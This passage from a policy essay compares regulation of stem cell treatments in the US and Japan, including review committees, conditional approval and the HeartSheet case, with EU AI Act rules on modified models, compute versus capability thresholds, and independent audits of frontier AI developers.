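| 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, no systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Under | Over |

In the first two rows, the larger modifier does the same work on the same model, but it becomes a provider only if it doesn't know how much compute the original developer used.

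The test for cells measures the effect of a change, while the indicator for AI measures the effort that went into it. A clinic can make SVF in a single operation, but SVF still fails the FDA's test because the processing destroys the fat's structure. If the agency had used the Commission's method, it would have compared the clinic's work with the work the body did to grow the fat, and SVF would have passed easily.

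The Commission has reasons for choosing a relative compute threshold. Many small companies modify models, and they can count operations far more cheaply than they can test for every change in behavior. The threshold also adjusts for model size, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and says it chose the criterion with the future in mind.

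The outcome is less clear when a small modification has a large effect. The guidelines call the one-third line "indicative" and say each case needs its own assessment, so the Commission could perhaps treat a dangerous small modification as a new model. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies that this means using more than a third of the original compute. A company that read this and used 0.033% of the original compute would reasonably conclude that it had not become a provider.

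A modifier who crosses the line with an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full duties of that tier. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. This seems to assume that developers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is doubtful when thousands of strangers are altering an open-weight model.

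The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run starts as part of that model's lifecycle, so the developer's changes don't create a new model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing the risks throughout the lifecycle.

### Measuring the effect of a change

A closer equivalent of the minimal manipulation test would compare how the model behaves before and after modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research center, sets out two ways to do this.

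The method they prefer gives each model a score in four broad areas of ability, one of which is quantitative and logical reasoning. It then adds up the differences:

$$d(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

Here *C<sub>o,i</sub>* is the original model's score in area *i* and *C<sub>a,i</sub>* is the altered model's. If the original scores 4, 5, 4 and 5, and the altered model scores 4, 5, 4 and 6, the distance is 1. A regulator would treat the altered model as new if the distance exceeded some limit. The formula can also track a series of modifications, because small changes in the same direction add up.

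The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions, including the probability each model gives to every option. It corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. This method detects narrow changes better, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

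Pacchiardi and colleagues preferred broad scores because general-purpose models are, by definition, good at many things. This could be the wrong choice for safety, because broad scores barely change if further training makes a model much better at one dangerous task. Ability scores might also stay the same if training changed only what the model was willing to do. They recognize that such changes can alter a model's risks, and leave ways of measuring them to later work.

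A regulator of modified models would have to decide whether the relevant characteristic is general ability, skill at particular dangerous tasks or the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The FDA made a similar choice when it judged fat by its ability to cushion. The study sets no limits for either method and treats setting them as a policy choice. According to the study, developers probably won't soon be able to predict how much a given amount of further training will change a model, so somebody would have to test each model after it is modified.

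### When does a new use change the tier?

Homologous use corresponds most closely to intended purpose. Under the FDA's rules, a new use can move cells to the strict tier even if nobody has altered them. Similarly, the AI Act requires providers to reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A company can also move a system up a tier by repurposing it, for example by using an ordinary AI office assistant to screen job applicants.

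But this rule applies to finished systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that it can't simply be extended to general-purpose models, because they have no intended purpose to change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that even a finished system's purpose and risk tier are harder to discern when the system is general-purpose or acts as an agent.

General chatbots that give medical advice illustrate the problem. European and American law both define a medical device by its intended purpose, so a company that sells an app for diagnosing chest pain is selling a medical device. If a company instead sells a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice, it has claimed no medical purpose, even though the assistant could run on the same model as the app and give a user the same answer.

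In 2016 the US Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device to exclude some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exclusion does not cover software that advises patients, so the developer of a public chatbot has more reason to insist that its product has no medical purpose.

A regulator doesn't have to accept a disclaimer. The FDA could look at advertising, as it does with cell clinics, and act against an AI company whose advertisements showed people checking their symptoms. But if the company avoided such advertising, the regulator would have little other evidence. SVF fails the processing test no matter what the clinic claims, but there is no similar second test for chatbots. The EU's draft rule on multi-purpose systems would cover a provider that said nothing about high-risk uses, but it could also encourage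 companies to add more disclaimers.

Regulators could instead ask the chatbot medical questions and classify it by its answers. This would be harder to evade, but almost any capable assistant would then count as a medical device, and by the same logic as a legal adviser and a recruiter. It seems more workable to regulate the companies that promote a chatbot for health, and to require general assistants to handle emergencies safely. The second requirement would govern a model's behavior and apply regardless of its intended purpose or training compute.

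### Should the line measure compute or capability?

Compute is useful mainly because regulators can know it early. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that developers can estimate compute before training starts and that outsiders, such as companies that rent out computing power, may be able to verify it. Compute also tends to rise with both capability and cost, so a compute threshold directs attention to the developers with the most resources. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, but advise against using it to track a particular level of capability, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach any given level.

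Compute has become a less reliable guide. Some models now do much of their work after training, by reasoning at length before they answer. Developers also train models on data generated by other models, which makes it harder to decide what to count.

Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that compute thresholds have no basis in technical reality. In one of their examples, models had to outline an object in a picture from a description of it. A model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 on average, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This shows that a small specialized model can beat a much larger one at one task, but not that small models are as capable overall, and the EU's presumption is about overall capability. Still, a criminal may only need a model that is good at one task, and a threshold for general capability would miss that model.

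A capability threshold would be closer to the actual concern than a compute threshold. Strict rules would apply to any model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, however little compute its developer had used. They would also apply if a small modification gave a model that ability. The main drawback is that nobody can measure a capability until the model exists, and by then the developer may already have spent the money to train it, or someone may have stolen the weights.

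The measurements are also unreliable. Wang, Barocas and two colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) that an evaluator of a hiring algorithm knows what to test, because the algorithm has one task and a set of known outcomes to check against. A general-purpose model has neither. Standard test questions often look nothing like the work people give the model, and its performance can change a great deal with the wording of a request or a little further training. A low score on a dangerous capability may therefore only show that the testers didn't find the right approach.

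The two kinds of threshold work best in sequence. Compute can determine which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, and the test results can determine what those developers must do next. The AI Act already partly works this way, since a developer can use test results to challenge the presumption and the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the compute threshold. The order would have to be different for companies that modify existing models, because a compute threshold would miss most of the changes that matter. A short set of tests for dangerous skills and for whether a model complies with harmful requests would be more useful, at least for companies that modify the most capable models and offer them to the public.

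Wang and Barocas would rather regulate uses than models. They argue that a children's story, a loan decision and a piece of computer code raise such different concerns that any rule covering the model behind all three will be broad but shallow. Their argument is persuasive when a business such as a bank or an employer chooses the use, because a regulator can find the business and apply the law for its sector. It works less well when someone downloads an open-weight model to commit fraud, because that person won't declare an intended purpose.

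## Can outside committees or auditors do the regulator's checking?

The tier of a treatment or model determines how much checking it should get, but a regulator may not have the staff to do that checking. Japan's Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine has left most of this work to committees outside the government since November 2014.

Before the Act, Japan's health ministry had little power over private clinics. Two laws from 1948 gave doctors wide freedom to use unapproved treatments, and the government's guidance on stem cells had no legal force. In 2010, a patient of a South Korean company died of a blocked artery in the lung after a private clinic in Japan treated them with their own stem cells. *Reflection on the enactment and impact of safety laws for regenerative medicine* (Takashima, Morrison and Minari, 2021) counts this death among the main reasons the ministry convened the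 panel whose report became the basis of the Act.

The panel had trouble defining what the law should cover. Defining regenerative medicine by its results would have left out every treatment that was still unproven, and those were the ones the panel was worried about. Legislators defined it by its aim instead, although this meant that treatments that regenerate nothing would qualify.

### From plan to patient

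Under Japan's *Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine* (Japanese Law Translation, 2013), a clinic must first write a plan that describes the treatment, the source and processing of the cells, and the safety measures. The clinic chooses the committee that will review the plan and must name it in the plan. The committee gives an opinion on whether the plan meets the ministry's standards, and the clinic files the plan and the opinion with the ministry.

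The next step depends on the risk class. The table's figures come from *Status of Implementation of the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine* (Japan's health ministry, 2026).

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical treatment | Embryonic, reprogrammed or genetically altered cells, or cells from another person | The patient's own stem cells, grown in culture | Concentrated blood platelets for dental work, immune cells for cancer |
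| Reviewer | Special certified committee, then the ministry | Special certified committee | Any certified committee |
| Wait after filing | 90 days | None | None |
| Active plans, end of 2025 | 17 | 2,382 | 4,304 |

Japan also uses the homologous use test. A patient's own stem cells go into Class III if the clinic doesn't culture them and uses them for their usual job, and into Class II otherwise. Most immune cell treatments for cancer are in Class III because they neither contain stem cells nor aim to rebuild part of the body, although the patients may be very ill.

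For Class I, the ministry consults an expert council during the 90 days and can order changes. In the other two classes, a clinic can start selling the treatment as soon as it files the paperwork. The Act doesn't require a controlled trial showing that a treatment works, and the ministry says it does not confirm the safety or scientific validity of the plans it receives. (Companies that want to market a cell product use a separate law, which also allows conditional approval.) Of the 6,770 plans active in March 2026, 98.8% were for treatment rather than research, and most patients in those treatment plans paid for their own treatment.

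Hospitals, clinics, academic societies and some other organizations can set up a committee. The ministry certifies it for three years if its members have suitable medical and legal expertise, its makeup is unlikely to prevent fair review, and any fees it charges are reasonable given its costs. In June 2026 there were 87 ordinary committees and 80 special committees, and the special ones must meet higher standards of expertise and independence.

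Clinics rarely use committees run by universities and public institutions. By the ministry's count, these reviewed only 13 of the 1,079 new treatment plans in fiscal 2025. Committees run by private associations and foundations reviewed 698, up from 240 three years earlier. A committee that clinics find too demanding can easily lose their business to another, though the figures don't prove that clinics are looking for lenient reviewers. Universities may be slower or may not want the work.

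### What the committees let through

In 2019, after its advisory council raised concerns, the ministry commissioned studies of the committees' work. Tsunakuni Ikka of the National Cancer Center Japan, Misao Fujita of Kyoto University and eight colleagues published the results in *Difficulties in ensuring review quality performed by committees* (2023). They looked only at Class II treatments. Kyoto University's *Questionable practices identified by an examination of therapeutic plan reviews* gives the numbers.

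The researchers first checked the evidence for safety in 351 plans, which cited 2,495 references. In 88 plans, or 25%, the evidence was questionable. Some cited nothing at all, and others relied on untraceable sources, on journals that publish almost anything for a fee, or on work that included no clinical studies. The study checked only what the plans cited on safety, not whether the treatments worked, so some of the remaining 75% may be ineffective. News reports often describe the result more broadly, as a quarter of the treatments lacking scientific support.

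The researchers then compared the target disease with the doctors' specialties in 391 plans. The two clearly didn't match in 55 of them, and in another 62 they couldn't tell. The committees had reviewed all of these plans, and checking a doctor's specialty doesn't take advanced knowledge of stem cells.

The likely explanation is in the paperwork. Of 371 plans, 241 had the same title as another plan, and most of those had nearly identical supporting documents. File data showed that some users had prepared consent forms for several plans. The copied plans often went to the same few committees. Through internet searches, the researchers found four companies that appeared to help clinics write their plans while also helping to run the committees that reviewed them. The researchers couldn't see contracts or payments, so the companies' influence over particular decisions is an inference.

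Later cases support this. *Amendments to ASRM* (Ikka, Hatta and Fujita, 2024) describes a committee that reviewed 45 plans in one hour, an average of 80 seconds each. Another committee had reviewed at least 32 cancer treatments, though its medical experts were five dentists, a doctor from a cosmetic clinic and a pharmacist.

The busiest Class II committee had reviewed 318 active treatment plans by August 2024, between a sixth and a fifth of the national total. The medical device company that ran its office also sold help with preparing plans. The committee had accepted a plan to treat menopausal symptoms by infusing stem cells from fat, and at least three patients at one clinic then developed vision problems. The clinic reported the harm, as it should have. The committee blamed a solvent used to preserve the cells and approved a change in how the clinic gave the infusions, but its minutes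 show that it didn't tell the clinic to stop treatment while the committee looked for the cause.

Committees can only react to harm they hear about. Ikka, Hatta and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine in Japan ensure "safety"?*, compared treatments under the Act with three cell products reviewed by Japan's drug regulator. Makers of the approved products reported one adverse event for every three or four treatments, while clinics working under the Act reported fewer than one for every 10,000.

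That is a difference of more than 2,500 times. Some of it must be real, because the three approved products are for severe conditions and many of the clinics' treatments are platelet injections, which are fairly mild. But clinics also infuse cultured cells into the bloodstream and treat people with cancer, so it's hard to believe the risks differ by anywhere near that much. Underreporting is a much better explanation for most of the difference.

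### The Tokyo death

On August 20, 2025, a woman in her fifties was being treated for chronic pain at a clinic in Tokyo's Ginza district with an infusion of stem cells grown from her own fat. Her condition suddenly worsened during the infusion, and she died the same day. The clinic then changed its name before filing its report a week after her death. Two days after the report, the ministry ordered the clinic and Kohjin Bio, the company that grew the cells, to suspend this treatment and similar ones. It was the ministry's first emergency order over a patient's death.

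Inspectors visited both sites in early September. According to the ministry's improvement order to Kohjin Bio (2026), the company's own measurements in July and August had often found more bacteria in its clean areas than its limits allowed, and it had not followed its procedure for dealing with this. The company had never carried out the yearly quality review its manual required, and had stopped its regular self-inspections in 2020.

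According to the ministry's summary of the case, inspectors found that the clinic was poorly prepared for emergencies and had made statements that did not match the facts. The clinic had also thrown away the leftover cells, which investigators needed to find the cause of death. It claimed that the patient had died of anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction. The ministry still hadn't established the cause when it ordered Kohjin Bio to improve in January 2026. The clinic had closed in November, before the ministry could issue it a similar order.

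So we can't say that a better committee would have saved this patient, but a committee that only reads a plan cannot find bacteria in a factory. The case also drew attention to the committees because critics had already warned about them. *Woman dies after unproven regenerative medicine at clinic in Japan* (2025) reported that Masayo Takahashi, a leading Japanese stem cell scientist, wrote that she had repeatedly complained to ministry panels about permission being granted through "a nominal review".

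In March 2026 a second patient died during an infusion for chronic pain, at a different clinic in Ginza. The ministry also asked related clinics to stop, but one in Fukuoka resumed treatment and received its own emergency order in April. The ministry's slides from August 2026 list further violations by the clinics and cell makers involved. The cause of this death was also still unknown then. In November 2026 the ministry suspended a cancer treatment at another Tokyo clinic, which had not reported several serious illnesses suspected to be linked to the treatment, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

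### What the law did achieve

Defenders of the Act can point out that most of this evidence exists because of it. The Act required clinics to file their plans, committees to publish their minutes, and the ministry to publish yearly totals. Ikka and Fujita's team could count mismatched doctors and copied documents only because they had a public list to work from.

The ministry also gained the power to inspect a clinic, order it to change a plan and suspend a treatment immediately. Anyone who defies an emergency order can go to prison for up to three years. Between 2016 and 2018 the ministry used these orders against several clinics that were giving patients stored umbilical cord blood without filing a plan. After the 2025 death, it stopped the treatment two days after receiving the report, whereas in 2010 it had no comparable power.

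But these benefits came from registration and the ministry's own powers, and Japan could have had both without the committees. The committees may have made things worse by making clinics appear to have government backing. Of 254 clinic websites in the 2023 research, 132 used phrases such as "approved by the MHLW" (the ministry) or "reviewed by a nationally certified committee". Jiji Press's *Deaths, Violations Occur in Patient-Paid Regenerative Care* (2026) reports that people often mistake the committees' review for government approval.

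The number of active Class II plans grew from 60 at the end of 2015 to 2,382 ten years later. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, because demand was rising and the technology was spreading. But the Act let clinics legally sell these treatments without proving that they work, and the committees seldom stopped them.

### The 2024 amendment

The Japanese parliament amended the Act in June 2024, after members had discussed Ikka and Fujita's findings, and the changes took effect on May 31, 2025. One change extended the Act to gene therapy inside the body, in which a doctor gives the patient material that directly alters genes or their activity. The Act had previously covered genetic changes only to cells outside the body, so private clinics could sell gene therapy inside the body to cancer patients without review under the Act.

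The other main change tightened oversight of the committees. Officials can now enter the offices of an organization that runs one, examine its records and question its staff. The ministry must refuse certification to an organization that, within the past three years, has committed a serious wrong in its review work or lost a certification. An organization can't avoid this by closing its committee while the ministry is preparing to revoke the certification.

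This addressed the lack of oversight of the committees, about ten years after they started work. But clinics still choose their own committees, and the fee rules cap what a committee may charge but don't change who pays. The ministry's list of recent cases up to April 2026 includes orders against clinics and cell makers but none against a committee. In one of those cases, two people went into septic shock after infusions of immune cells meant to prevent cancer, and the clinic's committee let the treatment continue before anyone had properly investigated.

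The ministry has since started a wider review. The terms of reference for its working group (2026) cover the risk classes, the committees' review system, and how to judge whether treatments sold outside research are justified. In July 2026 it also asked clinics, committees and cell makers to inspect themselves. Relying on self-inspection seems optimistic, because Kohjin Bio had skipped its own inspections for years.

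### Ethics boards in the United States

American clinics can find lenient reviewers too. FDA-regulated research on people generally needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board. Some of these boards are businesses independent of any hospital or university, and whoever runs the study can choose one and pay it. A clinic that sells injections and calls them a study can then advertise the board's approval, although this doesn't replace the FDA's permission.

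Ikka and colleagues point to a board in Texas that the FDA moved to disqualify in 2016. Several of its members had helped write the research plans and consent forms that they later approved, which is much the same conflict of interest as in Japan. The board had also reviewed plans carelessly and failed to keep minutes.

A company that can choose its review board needs to find only one careless board, even if most are careful. In *Human Subjects Research* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office describes an undercover test in which its investigators invented a surgical gel and sent a plan for testing it on people to three boards. Two rejected the plan, but the third approved it.

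### Would AI audits have the same faults?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six technology companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

Requiring an independent auditor prevents a developer from grading itself, but leaves open who picks the auditor, who pays, and who inspects the auditor's work. Those three details would mostly determine how far AI auditing repeats the faults of Japan's committees, which were also supposed to be independent.

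If developers can choose their auditors and drop them after a bad report, auditors will have the same reason to be lenient that Japan's committees have. The pressure could be even stronger, because there are only a few large frontier developers and an auditor that lost one could lose much of its income, while a Japanese committee can afford to lose one clinic out of hundreds. But the small number of developers also makes supervision much easier. State officials could read every audit of a large developer in full, which Japan's ministry could hardly do with more than a thousand new plans a year.

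Pollution control provides good experimental evidence on how to fix this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

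A state could copy most of this by charging developers a fee, using the money to hire auditors and assigning them itself. Checking the auditors by repeating their measurements would be harder. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but test results for AI models vary much more, so a disagreement would be weaker evidence that the first auditor had been careless or dishonest. Random assignment also works badly if only two or three firms can do the job.

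Lack of expertise is the fault most likely to recur, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, used to work for them, or hope to. A strict ban on past ties could leave audits to people who know too little, like the dentists reviewing cancer treatments. It seems better to let former employees take part after a waiting period, bar them from auditing companies in which they still hold shares, and publish the names and qualifications of everyone on the team. But a firm that helps a developer write its safety framework (its published plan for testing and managing severe risks) should be strictly barred from auditing the framework's quality.

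What an auditor can examine matters as much as who the auditor is. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework could give a clean report to a company whose framework is very weak. An auditor who only reads documents would be like the Japanese committees, which saw a plan but never the factory. AI auditors would need to run their own tests on the models, including versions without the usual safeguards, and to see the developer's internal incident records. The low number of harms reported by Japanese clinics is a good reason not to rely on a company's own list of incidents.

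Someone also has to inspect the auditors from the start. The United States learned this after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also been earning large consulting fees from it. In 2002, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It also barred those firms from selling many other services to the same clients and had independent directors, rather than managers, choose the auditor. Companies still pay their auditors, so the system is a compromise, but it is much stronger than what Japan had before 2025. An AI regulator could similarly repeat part of a few audits each year and remove audit firms that had missed obvious problems.

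Developers would probably advertise a clean audit, as stem cell clinics advertised their committees. A compliance audit doesn't show that a model is safe, so the rules should require developers to publish what the auditor tested, what it wasn't allowed to see and what it found. The rules should also forbid developers from calling the result government approval.

All of this is feasible for a few very large companies. If legislators extended the same duty to the thousands of businesses that modify existing models, the audit market would look much more like Japan's, with many small clients who want a cheap certificate and reviewers who can earn a living by approving copied paperwork. Registering those businesses and directly inspecting a random sample would probably work better than compulsory audits.

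## Can a product be released first and studied afterwards?

Japan's two main laws on cell therapy took effect in 2014. One set up the committees that review the treatments clinics give their own patients. The other covers companies that want to sell a cell product nationwide, and it lets the health ministry approve a product before anyone has shown that it works. The company then has a few years to collect the missing evidence from patients who receive the product.

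### What conditional approval requires

For ordinary approval, a company must demonstrate that its product works. *Country-specific regulation and international standardization of cell-based therapeutic products* gives three criteria for conditional approval. The product must be non-uniform, as living cells usually are because they vary between donors and batches. The evidence must allow officials to presume that the product has the claimed effect. Any harm must be small enough, compared with that presumed effect, for the product to be worth using.

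The approval lasts for up to seven years and comes with conditions, such as limiting the treatment to suitable hospitals. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews products for the ministry, expects the company to enroll every patient in a follow-up study and to report regularly. PMDA checks the study plan before the approval. The company loses permission to sell the product unless it applies again before the deadline, and the product also leaves the market if the results don't confirm the effect.

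In an ordinary trial, the company usually pays for the experimental treatment. Under conditional approval, Japan's public health insurance pays most of the price and patients pay a share. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* points out that patients are therefore subsidizing the company's development costs.

Japan's early approval system makes most sense for people who are likely to die before a long trial could finish. It also had an economic purpose. Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*, trace it to a growth policy meant to make Japan a world leader in regenerative medicine.

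### HeartSheet

The first product to receive conditional approval was HeartSheet, from the Japanese medical device company Terumo. It was for people whose severe heart failure was caused by poor blood supply to the heart and had stopped responding to drugs and surgery. Doctors took muscle from the patient's thigh, technicians grew its cells into thin sheets, and surgeons opened the chest and laid five sheets on the heart.

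The evidence came from seven patients, with no comparison group. Researchers judged the effect by a measure they chose only afterwards, the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that each beat pumps out. It was unchanged in five patients and worse in two. The ministry still approved HeartSheet in September 2015, for five years. Of the four early conditional approvals that Hakariya and colleagues examined, this was the only one with no reported improvement. The treatment cost 14.76 million yen, or about $99,000.

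Terumo planned to compare 60 treated patients with 120 similar patients who received only standard care. The main outcome was the time until a patient died of heart disease. To calculate how many patients it needed, Terumo assumed that 25% of the comparison group would die of heart disease within two years, against 5% of the HeartSheet group. It therefore expected HeartSheet to prevent four out of five of these deaths, although the treatment had not improved any patient's ejection fraction.

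Halfway through the five years, fewer than ten patients had joined the study. Hospitals took longer than expected to sign contracts, and in January 2019 the ministry extended the deadline by three years. HeartSheet therefore had eight years of conditional approval, one more than the normal maximum.

PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) gives the results. Of the first 60 patients who had muscle removed, 11 never received the sheets, mostly because their cells failed quality checks. Ten of the 49 treated patients died (20%), compared with 29 of the 102 patients in the comparison group (28%).

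The treated patients were on average ten years younger, which may partly explain why these raw figures favor HeartSheet. To adjust for this, the analysts used nine characteristics, such as age and kidney function, to estimate how likely each patient was to be in the treated group. They then used these estimates, called propensity scores, to weight the patients so that the two groups resembled each other. After this adjustment, treated patients died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.8 to 4.4, so the study doesn't show that HeartSheet was harmful, but it gave no sign that the treatment prolonged life.

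Treated patients appeared to improve more than the comparison group, but the doctors rating their symptoms knew who had received the sheets. On the doctors' four-step scale, the share of treated patients in the two worst classes fell from 98% to 26% within a year, compared with a fall from 93% to 65% in the comparison group. When a central laboratory measured the ejection fraction, it found an average fall of about one percentage point in both groups.

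Terumo argued that the symptom ratings, and a possible benefit among less ill patients, showed that HeartSheet worked. PMDA replied that the ratings could be biased and that the other favorable results were inconsistent or were based on incomplete data. It also judged the risks unacceptable, because patients were having major surgery for no demonstrated benefit. A ministry panel refused full approval on July 19, 2024. Terumo announced the next day that it would stop selling the product, according to Pharma Japan's *Terumo to End Sale of HeartSheet after Panel’s Thumbs-Down* (2024).

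Hakariya and colleagues conclude that the refusal was scientifically fair but doubt that HeartSheet deserved conditional approval at all. Both judgments seem right. The regulator set a test in advance and enforced the result against a domestic company, which many approval systems fail to do. But it took almost nine years to remove a product that had never looked effective. At least 56 people had the sheets put on their hearts. At the listed price, those sheets cost about 830 million yen, excluding surgery.

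Another early product, a gene therapy for blocked leg arteries called Collategene, did have a small randomized trial behind it. Ulcers shrank in all 11 treated patients and in two of the five who received a placebo. But its follow-up study also failed to confirm the effect, and its maker withdrew it. The remaining two products, one for spinal cord injury and one for brain tumors, were still conditionally approved in November 2024, so none of the first four had earned full approval nearly ten years after the system started.

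### ReHeart and Amchepry

On March 6, 2026, the ministry conditionally approved two more products, the first in the world made from induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells). These are adult cells, for instance from blood or skin, that scientists have reprogrammed so they can turn into almost any tissue. ReHeart, from the startup Cuorips, is a sheet of heart muscle cells for much the same patients as HeartSheet. Amchepry, from Sumitomo Pharma, is made of young nerve cells that surgeons inject into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease to replace the cells that make the chemical dopamine.

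All eight patients who had received ReHeart had fewer symptoms and better heart function, according to *Japan gives first-ever approval to regenerative medicine products using iPS cells* (2026), an article from JST, Japan's science funding agency. Medical News Today, however, reports that the gains in heart function were modest and not statistically significant, although patients could exercise significantly harder after a year. Seven patients had received Amchepry. The transplanted cells made dopamine in all six whose response doctors could evaluate, and four patients' symptoms improved.

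Neither trial found a serious safety problem, but trials this small can easily miss one. If a treatment eventually caused tumors in one patient out of five, the chance of seeing none among eight would be

$$0.8^8 \approx 0.17$$

or about one in six. Tumors are a particular worry with iPS cells, because any that remain unspecialized after a transplant can keep multiplying.

Both companies have seven years to confirm the benefits. The targets are 75 patients for ReHeart and 35 for Amchepry, according to Jiji Press' *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026). Cuorips will compare its 75 ReHeart patients with 150 patients from a separate study who receive standard care. Under the plan described in PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2026), a patient counts as a success if, after a year, their peak oxygen use during exercise has risen by at least 10% and their heart has not become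 noticeably larger. Cuorips expects 40% of treated patients to succeed, compared with 20% of those receiving standard care.

This test is easier to pass than HeartSheet's. It uses exercise capacity as a proxy for survival, and exercise capacity depends partly on how hard a patient tries, which is why the plan also measures the heart. The statistical threshold is also looser: if ReHeart did nothing, it would have about a one in 20 chance of passing by luck, compared with one in 40 for HeartSheet. Exercise training could produce the same improvement, so after its expert advisers raised the problem, PMDA required Cuorips to record each patient's rehabilitation.

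### The argument over control groups

Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist in California, called the approvals premature in The Niche's *Japan panel OK's 2 iPS cell therapies despite little data* (2026). He wants larger trials before the therapies are sold, with patients randomly assigned to the treatment or a placebo and not told which they received. The placebo would be sham surgery, in which surgeons drill into the skull or open the chest without implanting any cells.

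One reader of his blog replied that this would be unethical and wouldn't work. The sham patients would also need months of drugs that suppress the immune system, and any of them could find out the truth by having a scan. Cuorips likewise told PMDA that a randomized trial was ethically infeasible because the treatment involves opening the chest. PMDA accepted outside controls as unavoidable in practice.

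This defense is weak for Parkinson's disease. In the 1990s, early reports on transplants of fetal brain cells were encouraging. Two American groups then ran trials with sham surgery, published in 2001 and 2003. Neither found a significant benefit on its main measure, and some patients developed uncontrolled movements. BlueRock Therapeutics, owned by Bayer, has since started a sham-controlled trial of a product similar to Amchepry, with about 100 patients.

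The objection to deceiving patients is stronger for heart surgery, but a randomized trial doesn't have to deceive them. Cuorips expects to treat only about 88 people in five years. If more patients than that are suitable, a lottery could decide who goes first, and those still waiting would form a much fairer comparison group than patients from a separate study. The waiting patients would know they had not been treated, which would make the symptom ratings unreliable but have far less effect on a count of deaths.

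### Who pays while the evidence comes in

After the ministry approves a product, a government council sets its price and can delay insurance coverage. In June 2025 it delayed coverage of Elevidys, a conditionally approved gene therapy, over safety concerns. The council had called for a rethink of how insurance covers conditionally approved products a few weeks after the HeartSheet refusal. In November 2025 it backed halving the profit allowance in their prices, as Pharma Japan's *Chuikyo Backs Halving Profit Coefficient for Conditionally Approved Regenerative Medicines* reported, and new pricing rules followed in January. An industry group warned that the change could discourage research.

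Amchepry was listed for insurance after the new rules and still costs 55.3 million yen, according to Tsukazaki's report in Toyo Keizai (2026), almost four times as much as HeartSheet. Hiroshi Kawaguchi, a Japanese surgeon who spoke to Medical News Today, argues that the system transfers biological and financial risk to patients and taxpayers. A lower profit margin reduces what the public loses on a failed product but gives the company little reason to finish its study sooner. Paying part of the price only after full approval would reduce the public's loss and also give the company a reason to finish sooner.

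The first commercial Amchepry patient, a woman in her fifties, had her operation in early October 2026, according to News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital*. Seven months of the seven years had passed by then.

### Four kinds of registry

Conditional approval depends on a registry, a list of everyone who received the product. "Registry" can also refer to several other kinds of list, and clinics have profited from the confusion.

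| Registry of | What it records | Who files |
|---|---|---|
| Establishments | Businesses that handle cells, and their products | The business, by law |
| Clinical trials | A study's plan, size and intended measurements, sometimes its results | Whoever runs the study, by law for many trials |
| Patient outcomes | Each patient's treatment and later health | Hospitals or the maker, by law or as a condition of approval |
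| Cell lines | Where a line of cells came from, the donor's consent, test results | Laboratories, often as a condition of funding |

A business in the FDA's lighter tier must register, but the agency accepts the form without evaluating the business's products. Cook, Richey and colleagues (2021), in *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses*, studied the websites of 59 such businesses in the southwestern United States. Thirteen mentioned the FDA in ways that could mislead patients, for example by advertising "FDA-registered" facilities. The register also left out many of the clinics that mattered most, because clinics that believed they qualified for the surgical exception had no reason to register. Researchers had to search the internet to count them.

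Trial registries exist so that researchers can't quietly drop a study with bad results or change what it was meant to measure. The main American one, ClinicalTrials.gov, is open to anyone running a study. The bioethicist Leigh Turner showed in 2017 that some stem cell businesses had listed studies there that patients paid to join, which made commercial treatments look like government-backed research. The practice may be less common than the attention it gets suggests. Only four of the 59 businesses mentioned a registered trial, while 42 used patient testimonials.

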